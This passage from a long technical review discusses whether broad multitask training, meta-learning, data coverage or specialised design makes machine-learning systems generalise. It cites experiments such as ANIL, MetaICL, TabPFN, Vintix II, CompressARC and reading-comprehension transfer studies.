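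In-context learning in language models resembles this closely. Given three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, a language model can translate the fourth with no change to its weights. The model practises this on ordinary text during training. In a list of countries and their capitals, for example, the early entries reveal the pattern, and a model that uses them will predict the later entries better. Each document of this kind works like a small task with its own examples, although nobody set any of the examples aside for testing. Researchers have used small regression problems to find out how many different tasks a network must train on before it learns in this way instead of memorising the tasks.

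The resemblance doesn't show how much a language model learns from its prompt. Three translated sentences might teach it something, or they might only indicate that the task is translation, which it could already do. It is similarly unclear how much MAML learns from the examples it gets for a new task.

### Rapid learning or reuse

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) examines what MAML's inner loop contributes. MAML might find starting parameters from which the inner loop can reorganise the whole network for a new task. Alternatively, the starting network might already compute useful features, such as textures and shapes, and the inner loop might only attach new labels to them.

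"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained a small network with four convolutional layers and a final layer, using the full MAML method, and then froze some of the layers during the inner loop at test time. On MiniImageNet with one example per class, accuracy was 46.9% with nothing frozen and 46.3% with all four convolutional layers frozen. With five examples per class, freezing them lowered accuracy a little more, from 63.1% to 61.0%. A direct comparison of the network's internal features before and after the inner loop also showed very little change outside the final layer.

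Raghu and colleagues then removed most of the inner loop from training as well. Their method, ANIL (almost no inner loop), adapts only the final layer. It scored 46.7% with one example and 61.5% with five, and trained 1.7 times as fast per step. They also tried discarding the final layer at test time and classifying each new picture by how similar its features were to those of the labelled examples. This scored 48.0% and 62.2%, so on this benchmark a network with no adaptation did about as well as MAML.

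These results favour feature reuse, but they don't make the meta-training pointless. Raghu and colleagues compared features from several kinds of training, using the same similarity rule each time:

| Training | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all the training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| No training (random features) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
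| Multitask training | 26.5% | 34.2% |

Meta-training produced clearly better features than ordinary classification. The poor score for multitask training is weaker evidence against multitask learning than it seems, because the tasks in this version shared a single final layer. The same output could mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in another, so the network was learning from contradictory labels. Caruana's networks avoided this problem by having a separate output for each task.

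Feature reuse may also result from the benchmark, since old features are likely to suit test photos from the same collection as the training photos. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that a variant called BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different domain. BOIL reverses ANIL by freezing the final layer in the inner loop, so the features have to change. Learning new features thus seems to matter more as the new task moves further from the old ones, and advocates of meta-learning most need it to work on such distant tasks.

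### Ordinary pretraining catches up

If MAML works mainly by supplying good features, a simpler way of getting them might work as well. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a network in the usual way on the meta-training data. For each new task they kept the network fixed and used the few labelled examples to train only a linear classifier, which takes weighted sums of the features. This baseline outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time. It improved further with self-distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of an earlier copy of itself.

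This seems to contradict the table above, where ordinary classification produced worse features than MAML, but the procedures differ. Raghu and colleagues compared pictures with a fixed similarity rule, whereas Tian and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each task. Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier can give more weight to the features that matter for the task at hand. So the table probably understates what ordinary training can do, and a weak baseline probably made the gains of 2017 look larger than they were.

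Reinforcement learning was a harder test, because an agent has to find out what earns a reward as well as how to get it. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, suspected that earlier successes there had come from easy tests. Running forwards instead of backwards, or with more friction, is in their view a variation on a task rather than a new one. The cheetah that MAML trained faced variations of this sort. They compared multitask training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, with three meta-learning methods:

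- Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, which also looks for a good starting point.
- RL², the recurrent method described above.
- PEARL, which summarises recent experience in a few numbers and uses the summary to work out what the task is.

In the easiest setting, agents played Coinrun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. They trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then had two million steps of play to adapt to each of 20 unseen levels. The multitask agents adapted fastest and finished with the best scores at all three training-set sizes, and training on more levels helped them. Reptile improved on the new levels but did less well, and RL² didn't improve.

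A simpler explanation for Reptile's result than a general failure of meta-learning is that Reptile learned less from its training levels, which likely made it a worse starting point for new ones. With 10,000 training levels, its average reward on those levels was only 5.3, compared with 7.5 for multitask training. With 100 levels, however, the two had nearly equal training rewards, 9.5 and 9.7, and the multitask agent still adapted better.

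The next test used a simulated robot arm with 11 tasks, such as pushing a button and taking the lid off a saucepan. Each agent trained on ten tasks and then tried the one left out, for five different choices of the held-out task. Multitask training with fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile, and both did far better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch.

PEARL's failure fits the multiplication example. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the ten training tasks looked so different that the agent could identify each one from a single glance at the scene, so it never learned to use its summary of recent experience and couldn't do so when given an unfamiliar task. When they made the tasks look more alike, by having the arm push buttons of different colours, PEARL could adapt to colours it hadn't seen. So varied tasks don't guarantee that a system learns to learn, because the tasks also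 have to be hard to tell apart without the examples.

Atari games were the hardest setting. Agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps to learn each of five others. No kind of pretraining helped reliably, and agents trained from scratch were competitive. Mandi and colleagues suspect that the games have too little in common, though they acknowledge that they had few training tasks for both Atari and the robot arm. Their results are good evidence that multitask training can match these three methods when training tasks are scarce, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with thousands of distinct tasks.

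### MetaICL and language

Min, Lewis and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language tasks in *MetaICL* (2021). They further trained a version of GPT-2 on many tasks from a pool of 142 datasets, which included question answering and text classification. At each training step, the model received 16 solved examples of one task followed by a new input, and learned to produce the answer. This applies the method of learning in the activations to a model already trained on a large amount of text. It differs from instruction tuning, which states each task in words.

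MetaICL did better on held-out tasks than the same GPT-2 model given 16 examples but no further training, so the examples alone don't explain the gain. It also did better than a model trained on the same tasks but given no examples in its input during training or testing. The gains were largest when the new tasks came from different domains than the training tasks, and a more varied set of training tasks increased them.

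The comparison with plain multitask training isn't entirely fair, because the multitask model had no examples of the new task. Min and colleagues also fine-tuned a multitask model on those examples, and it generally did better than MetaICL. This agrees with what Mandi and colleagues found for robots and games. MetaICL is still useful if a developer wants a model to handle a new task immediately, without separate training and a separate copy of the weights for each task.

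### Were the tasks too alike?

*The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) defends meta-learning against the results on images. It argues that the usual benchmarks are poorly suited to showing an advantage because their tasks are too similar. It introduces a measure of how much tasks vary and finds that when this measure is zero, MAML has the same accuracy as an ordinary network whose final layer has been refitted to the new task. A follow-up, *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), claims that this equivalence also holds when diversity is low.

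In the one-parameter example, if both tasks had the same loss, joint training and MAML would reach the same θ, which would be ideal for both tasks, and preparing to adapt would gain nothing. MAML's solution differed from the joint one only because the tasks had different optimal values of θ and adaptation could correct the error on one more easily than on the other.

MiniImageNet also shows why the number of training tasks can be a misleading measure of breadth. Choosing five classes from 64 gives more than 7.6 million different tasks, but they all involve sorting photos into five of the same 64 classes. A network that can recognise those 64 classes has good features for every training task.

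So the reply plausibly explains why simple methods matched MAML on images. It doesn't establish that meta-learning does better when tasks are more varied, which *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* offers only as a conjecture. The conjecture can hold only up to a point, because tasks with nothing in common give a learner nothing to carry over. On Mandi and colleagues' account, the Atari games may have been too different from one another. The robot tasks had more in common and were still quite varied, yet meta-learning only matched fine-tuning on them. But with ten training tasks, the experiment was too small to refute the conjecture.

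### Where learning to learn has worked

The most convincing success so far is in making predictions from tables. A hospital might have a few thousand rows of patient data and want to predict one column, such as whether a patient will return within a month, from the others. The usual method is to train a new model for every table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues instead trained a single network, TabPFN, to learn from any small table it receives (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*, 2025).

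TabPFN was trained on millions of synthetic tables. To make each one, a program generates random causal relationships between columns, fills in the rows accordingly, and hides some entries of one column. The network takes in the complete rows and predicts the hidden entries. Because the relationships differ from table to table, the network can't memorise an answer and has to infer the relationships from the rows it is given. It makes predictions for a user's real table in the same way, with no change to its weights.

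Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN beat previous methods by a wide margin on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. A later version, TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025), handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

This is a more demanding test than classifying new kinds of photo, because the real tables came from many fields and none had been in the original training data. It also clearly shows that a system can do well on new mappings from inputs to outputs. But TabPFN always does the same kind of task, filling in a column of a table, and it can do this only where the real relationships resemble those the program generates. It has learned how to learn from tables, which wouldn't be expected to let it do a different kind of task, such as translation.

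DiscoRL applies meta-learning to the learning rule itself, whereas MAML improves the starting point and leaves the rule unchanged. Researchers normally hand-design the rule that a reinforcement-learning agent uses to change its behaviour in response to rewards. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) makes that rule a neural network. An inner loop trains many agents with the current rule, and an outer loop changes the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

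The team first developed a rule on 57 Atari games. It beat the existing hand-designed rules on Atari and did well on other kinds of game that were not used to develop it. They then added two more collections, for a total of 103 environments, and developed a second rule. It was about as good on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. Some of that improvement was expected because it was on the added collections, but the second rule also did better on Crafter, a survival game, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, neither of which was among the 103. A rule developed on simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari, so the kind of environment mattered as well as the number.

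DiscoRL supports the idea that breadth improves learning itself, in a sense that the image experiments could not. The rule carries over to new games as a better way to learn, but an agent that uses it still starts each game knowing nothing and needs a great deal of practice, not just a few examples, to become competent.

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of breadth. It describes a single network with 928 million parameters that controls simulated systems, including robot arms, cars and the heating of buildings. The training data cover 209 tasks in ten domains, and another 46 tasks are held out. In training, the network learns to predict what an expert controller would do in a given situation, using a shuffled set of earlier observations, actions and rewards from the same task. On a new task, it can start with an expert's demonstrations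 or rely only on its own attempts.

For three of the domains, Polubarov and colleagues also trained specialists, each on one domain alone. The specialists had the same architecture and settings as the generalist and were trained on as much data from their domain. The table gives scores on held-out tasks, where 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert.

| Domain | Demonstrations: specialist | Demonstrations: ten domains | No demonstrations: specialist | No demonstrations: ten domains |
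|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Industrial Benchmark (plant control) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SinerGym (energy use in buildings) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On the robot arm, adding data from nine other domains raised the score achieved with demonstrations by half. The amount of robot-arm data can't explain this substantial gain. In the other two domains, the specialists already performed almost as well as the expert, which left little room for improvement. The evidence for breadth here therefore comes from one domain with five held-out tasks.

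The design also leaves open whether the variety of the data helped or just the quantity. Because each domain supplied the same amount of data, the generalist was trained on roughly ten times as much in total as the robot-arm specialist. Adding as much data from a single other domain might have had the same effect, but nobody trained a model that way.

The result also doesn't extend to new domains. Vintix II has a separate input and output module for each group of tasks that share the same sensors and controls, so it can't operate a machine whose sensors and controls match none of those groups. Even within its ten domains, the held-out tasks vary in difficulty. In one domain, they use familiar simulated bodies with slightly altered gravity or a thicker surrounding fluid, and the network matched the expert. On unseen tasks for a pair of robot hands, it scored 0.07 with demonstrations and did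 worse than random behaviour without them.

TabPFN, DiscoRL and Vintix II all rely on tasks that a computer can generate. TabPFN is the clearest example, because its program can easily produce another table along with the hidden answers. Games and simulators supply as much practice as a developer's computing budget allows, and they calculate the reward automatically. Vintix II is a less clear example, because Polubarov and colleagues needed an expert controller for each task before they could collect data, and its 209 tasks are few compared with millions of tables.

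The guarantee in Baxter's theorem requires so many training tasks that only a program that generates them can supply enough, which suggests why it matters so much that tasks be easy to produce. But whoever writes the program also decides what the tasks have in common, and so which new tasks the system is prepared for. It is fairly easy to write a program that invents tables along with the correct answers, but much harder to write one that invents legal contracts and their summaries.

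## Two cases against: coverage and specialisation

Vintix II controlled a robot arm better when it was also trained on nine other domains, and GPT-2 began to translate and summarise without being deliberately trained to. Some researchers accept results like these but doubt that breadth produced a better learner, arguing instead that the extra data contained cases like the test cases. Others object that breadth is a wasteful substitute for data from the target domain or a design suited to that domain.

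### Coverage without generalisation

A small model makes the coverage objection precise. Suppose a learner never improves at handling the unfamiliar. It is right 90% of the time in a test domain that resembles at least one of its training domains, and 50% of the time in any other. Each training domain independently has a 1% chance of resembling the test domain. With n training domains, the chance of at least one match is

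P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

and the expected accuracy is 50% plus P times 40 points.

| Training domains | Chance of a match | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 75% |
| 200 | 87% | 85% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |

Average accuracy rises with the number of training domains and then levels off, much as it would if the learner were gradually learning a general skill. But in a domain that matches none of those it trained on, the learner does exactly as badly after 500 training domains as after one. A plot of average accuracy against the number of domains therefore can't show whether training on more domains has improved the learner.

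Some real test domains are rarer than others. If a rare one has only a 0.01% chance of resembling any given training domain, 500 training domains give it about a 5% chance of a match, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000. If the coverage view is right, broad training should therefore produce high average scores along with strange failures in rare cases.

Two measurements could distinguish coverage from generalisation. The first is accuracy on test cases at a known distance from everything in the training data. In the model above, accuracy on unmatched domains stays at 50% however many domains the developer adds, but it would rise if the learner were getting better at generalising. The second is the amount of data needed to learn each new task. If a learner that relies on coverage needs 1,000 examples to learn an unmatched task after training on 10 domains, it still needs 1,000 after training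 on 500, whereas a learner that had improved at generalising would need fewer.

Both measurements depend on what "resembles" means. A network that compares pictures by colour will treat a cow on a beach as similar to a camel in a desert, while one that compares them by shape will treat it as similar to other cows. If researchers take every success as proof that the test case was familiar, no result can count against the coverage view, so they have to choose a measure of similarity before the test. Training may also change which cases the network treats as similar, so that more of the world becomes familiar without any new cases in the data. Advocates of breadth hope for this kind of generalisation.

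### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes a learner very close to the one in the model. It is a hash table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and it responds to a new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. With enough data it could master any video game, because a computer can generate as many situations as it needs. How far it can generalise beyond the stored situations depends only on its similarity rule, which more data doesn't change. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to this table, though he allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly.

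One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying training data or by building in prior knowledge, as an engineer does when writing a chess program. That skill shows little about how the system would handle a task that is new to both the system and its developers. He calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation. Ordinary tests on held-out data don't measure it, because the system gets credit for whatever its developers knew about the task.

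He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both reach 90% on a set of unforeseen tasks. If one needs 100 examples per task and the other needs 10,000, they end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

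The GPT-2 paper proposes measuring systems across many tasks. Chollet objects that developers know the tasks in such collections in advance and can prepare for each one. By his definition, a longer list of known tasks measures more skills, but not the ability to acquire a new one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The question here depends little on how intelligence is defined. A company that needs a tumour detector for fifty known hospitals can reasonably get that skill by training on a lot of data, and Chollet agrees that this is a fair strategy. His argument matters when the system has to handle hospitals or tasks that nobody listed in advance.

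Chollet wrote a collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for the ability he had in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule is applied, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle. The puzzles assume only things that young children know, such as that objects persist and how to count. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

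Chollet's more recent position is less absolute. In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on a competition to solve these puzzles, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that models that reason at length before answering have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with new problems. But they still consider the leading models' reasoning "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". They think developers can reliably automate a kind of work, with no new science, when the training text covers enough of the relevant knowledge and a computer can check the results.

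This revised view is harder to test than the hash table view. A model that can reason about what it knows may solve a problem unlike any in its training data, as long as the data covered the ingredients. To refute the coverage view, someone would therefore have to show both that the problem was new and that its ingredients were missing from the data.

### Two students and ten thousand hours

Ilya Sutskever, Amodei's co-author on the GPT-2 paper, draws a different lesson from what followed. In November 2025, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests yet make baffling mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

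Part of Sutskever's explanation is how companies choose reinforcement-learning environments. When they trained models only to predict text, they hardly had to choose, because they used all the text they could get. But somebody has to decide which environments to build. Sutskever says he hears that every company has a team building them, and he thinks these teams, perhaps unintentionally, take their ideas from the tests on which the company wants to look good. If the models also generalise poorly, they will do better on the tests than in real work.

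Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student but are even more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate variations.

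The analogy describes the coverage view well but isn't evidence for it, and an advocate of breadth could use it too. Patel asks what the second student was doing before those 100 hours. A natural answer is that she had years of varied experience, which broad training tries to supply. Sutskever answers instead that such students have an "it" factor. Patel then suggests something closer to the coverage view, that training on web text already gives a model its 10,000 hours because the practice is somewhere in the text. Sutskever doesn't fully endorse this, saying it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its training text.

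His better argument is based on how people learn. A five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, yet Sutskever remembers that at that age he could recognise cars well enough to drive. He concedes that evolution may have prepared human vision for this. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone specifically for them, and people learn them from far less data than models do. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. If so, narrow experience doesn't have to cause poor generalisation, and the models' learning method is at fault.

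Sutskever says he has ideas about what that method is but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them, so outsiders can't yet assess his alternative. Like Amodei, he has a commercial interest in his view, because he runs SSI, a company that has raised $3 billion to pursue its own research.

Patel describes two options for developers if success in coding contests doesn't make a model a better programmer in general. They can add environments for everything else a programmer does, or they can ask why the skill didn't carry over and look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in others.

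Amodei doesn't accept that these are the only options, because he sees added environments as a way to make models generalise, not to cover every skill. In his own interview with Patel, he concedes that models learn less efficiently than people, since they train on trillions of words and no person sees that many. He calls this a genuine puzzle but says it probably doesn't matter. Models start from random numbers, whereas evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, so he places a model's training somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. On this view, a fair comparison with a human student starts after training, when the model learns from what is in its input, which Amodei says models do very well.

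The two positions differ on how many examples a broadly trained model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. This can be measured, though neither Amodei nor Sutskever gave figures. If Amodei is right, the model should need about as few examples as a person does, and the number should fall as training gets broader. If Sutskever is right, the number should stay high except where the model has already had the relevant practice in training.

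### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that narrow training data often doesn't determine which rule a learner adopts. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere. Advocates of breadth and of coverage, by contrast, both tend to assume that narrow data leads a learner to a particular wrong rule.

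In the cow and camel example, the background was the more accurate cue, so training the same network again would produce the same fault. If both cues were instead right 95% of the time, the photos would give no reason to prefer either, and something as arbitrary as the network's random starting values could determine which one it used.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. But in this model the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which comes to about 30% in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second. Researchers could tell them apart with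 a separate study of how long patients stay infectious, but not by counting the early cases more carefully.

They then looked for the same problem in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance details. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photos gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones.

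Medical data showed a similar pattern. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more on scans from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set, although the new camera supplied only 287 scans. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts eye pressure from genes, using a mostly British population. A version's performance on other British people was only weakly related to its performance on people from elsewhere (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the versions ranked in the same order on both groups).

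This need not conflict with the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, in which models kept nearly the same order on the new photos as on the old. Those models differed a good deal in quality, and the new photos came from the same repository as the old. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost equal scores on the original test, so those scores were little help in predicting which models would do better in conditions further from the training data.

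Underspecification explains why identically trained copies differ from one another, but not most of the drop in scores that they share. Training several copies, testing them under the conditions that matter and keeping the best would therefore recover little of that drop. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 copies would be expected to reach only about 25% on pixelated photos, still some 50 points below the score on ordinary photos. Selection would achieve even less on ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in unusual positions and settings, where the copies averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

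D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only some of the models a procedure could produce. Much better models with the same ordinary score may exist, but finding them would take a further constraint on training, such as more varied data or built-in knowledge of the problem. Their results strongly support the measurement half of the GPT-2 proposal. They also mean that a gap of a few points between one narrowly trained model and one broadly trained model proves little, because on pixelated photos a new seed alone could produce a gap that size.

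### The case for specialists

Advocates of specialisation point out that a model has a limited number of parameters. If it has to handle many tasks, fewer parameters are available for each, and the tasks may need different values for the same parameter. In the one-parameter example used earlier to explain MAML, joint training produced a compromise value that was ideal for neither task, whereas two specialist models would have had no error.

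A second parameter would remove that conflict, provided the input identified the task. So the argument is strongest for small models and for tasks that look alike but need different answers, and weaker for a very large model given instructions in words.

A more general argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can therefore beat chance on some problems only if it suits them. Chollet accepts the theorem but points out that it weights all conceivable problems equally, including vast numbers that would never arise in our universe. So although no learner can be good at every possible problem, the theorem doesn't rule out one that is good at every problem people care about.

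A specialised model can also rely on built-in structure instead of broad training. The clearest example is CompressARC, a model built to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (Liao and Gu, 2025, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*). It has 76,000 parameters, about 1/20,000 as many as the largest GPT-2. With no pretraining, it starts each puzzle from random parameter values and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, without the answer.

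CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. Its network turns random noise into a complete set of grids, and training adjusts the network and the noise to reduce the sum of two quantities, the amount of information the noise has to carry and the mismatch between the output and the puzzle's visible grids. Nothing constrains the missing grid, but Liao and Gu reason that the shortest description of the visible grids will probably capture the rule behind them and so fill in the missing one correctly.

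With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. CompressARC had no other puzzles to learn from, so its score can't come from training data that covered similar puzzles.

But the network may owe a lot of its skill to its designers' knowledge. Liao and Gu built it so that swapping colours or rotating the grids changes its output in the same way, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one pixel. They used the public training puzzles to help design these features. In Chollet's terms, some of the skill came from prior knowledge instead of data. The evaluation puzzles still had rules of their own, so the result isn't trivial, but the design suits coloured grids and little else. The system scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

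The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) relies less on hand-built operations and more on training. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained separate versions for Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles, each with at most 19 million parameters. The network keeps a proposed answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. During training, it learns from the correct answer at each round.

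TRM solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 85.3% of large mazes after training on 1,000 examples of each. It scored 44.6% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. These ARC-AGI scores beat those of several large language models of the time, but leading models now score far higher.

The detailed results favour specialisation more than the headline scores do. The design that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes when trained on them, and the design that worked on mazes scored only 74.7% on Sudoku. Doubling the number of layers lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises the examples when there are so few, though she says she has no theory to support this.

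"Few examples" needs qualifying, because she made 1,000 altered copies of each Sudoku and ARC puzzle, for instance by recolouring or rotating the ARC grids. Breadth is supposed to defeat shortcuts in the same way, by varying features that don't matter, but here a person chose the features. TRM also learns a separate label for each ARC puzzle, so it has to train on a puzzle's worked examples before it can attempt the puzzle. The benchmark allows this because the answer stays hidden, but it means TRM trains on data from its target.

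Later results suggest that the target data matters a lot. Liao and Gu list two ARC-AGI-1 scores for HRM, the larger system that TRM simplifies: 40.3% after training on both the training and the test puzzles, and 31% in a separate analysis by the ARC Prize organisers that used only the test puzzles. If the two runs are comparable, the worked examples of the test puzzles were enough for about three quarters of the score. The organisers also found that HRM's supposedly brain-like design added only about three points, while repeated correction of its own answers roughly doubled its accuracy.

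Researchers also disagree about why TRM works. Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks it needs to keep the answer separate from the notes so that neither is lost. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a rival conjecture, that keeping the answer helps by giving the network access to earlier steps, which a simple extra connection could also provide.

Chollet and colleagues report that the winning entry in the 2025 competition combined the approaches, using large amounts of synthetic training data and further training on each test puzzle. It scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CompressARC and TRM show that a system can solve puzzles with new rules without broad training. But their designers had to know in advance that the problems would be coloured grids, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent of rotating a grid for a task like summarising a contract.

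### Where the four views part

The advocates of breadth, meta-learning, coverage and specialisation expect different results in several situations:

- **An unfamiliar domain, with no examples from it.** Advocates of breadth expect accuracy to rise as developers add training domains, even if none of them is similar to the new one. On the coverage view, nothing changes until a similar one arrives.
- **A new task, with a few examples.** Advocates of meta-learning think that practice at adapting will reduce the number of examples needed by more than ordinary multitask training does. Those who favour coverage expect a saving only if the task resembles an old one. Specialists think the right built-in structure can save as much.
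- **A model of fixed size.** Specialists expect performance on each task to fall eventually as developers add unrelated tasks. Advocates of breadth expect shared features to make up for the crowding, at least in a large model.
- **A budget for 10,000 more slides.** If the developers know which hospital will use the detector, specialists would spend the whole budget there, and believers in coverage would accept slides from similar hospitals too. If the developers don't know, believers in coverage and advocates of breadth would both buy from many hospitals. They would disagree only about how the detector will do at a hospital unlike any of them.

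## Does training on more domains make a system robust in a new one?

A developer might buy slides from many hospitals in the hope that a tumour detector trained on them will also work at a new hospital. Few experiments test this by changing only the number of sources. The closest involve reading comprehension, video games, photographs and robots.

### Reading comprehension

By early 2019, the best systems matched or beat people's scores on SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, asked whether such systems had learned to answer questions or only to answer SQuAD's. They trained two models on SQuAD, one built on BERT and one on ELMo, an older pretrained language model. They then tested both, with no further training, on four other question sets:

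- TriviaQA has questions by trivia enthusiasts, paired with web pages.
- QuAC has a student questioning a teacher about a Wikipedia article.
- QA-SRL asks who did what in a single sentence.
- QA-ZRE asks for particular facts about people and things.

They also trained each model on all five sets together, along with two collections of sentence pairs. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the true answer.

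| Test set | BERT, SQuAD only | BERT, all sets | ELMo, SQuAD only | ELMo, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 | 32.9 | 57.1 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 54.3 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 | 60.2 | 88.5 |

The SQuAD-only scores are much lower on most of the other sets, and Yogatama and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a dataset rather than a task. But a low score in a new domain is a sign of poor generalisation only if a model trained in that domain does better. Their conclusion is right for TriviaQA and QA-ZRE, where training on the set itself raised BERT's score by more than 30 points. It is less clear for QuAC, where BERT scored 30 points lower than on SQuAD but training on QuAC recovered only 4 of those points. Most of that drop is probably because QuAC is harder.

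The "all sets" columns can't show that breadth helps in a new domain, because every test set was also a training set. In one further run, BERT trained on every set except SQuAD scored 62.9 on SQuAD. That is far above the 14.9 scored by a network of the same design trained on SQuAD without pretraining, but well short of 86.5. Without a model trained on just one of the other sets, we can't tell how much of the 62.9 came from the variety of training sets.

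Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, compared training on one question set with training on several, keeping the model and the total number of examples the same. They trained BERT separately on six question sets, using 75,000 examples from each, and on a mixture of five sets, using 15,000 examples from each. They tested the models on five smaller sets that none of them had trained on. ComplexQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions and ComQA pair questions with snippets from web searches, WikiHop has artificially worded questions that require combining several Wikipedia paragraphs, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, and the last column averages the five sets.

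| Training data | Complex-Questions | ComplexWeb-Questions | ComQA | WikiHop | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 23.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| NewsQA | 24.1 | 12.4 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| SearchQA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| TriviaQA, web snippets | 35.4 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 18.7 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 30.3 | 16.5 | 23.6 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.6 |
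| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 15.5 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Mixture of five | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 20.7 |
| The test set's own data | 30.8 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 36.1 |

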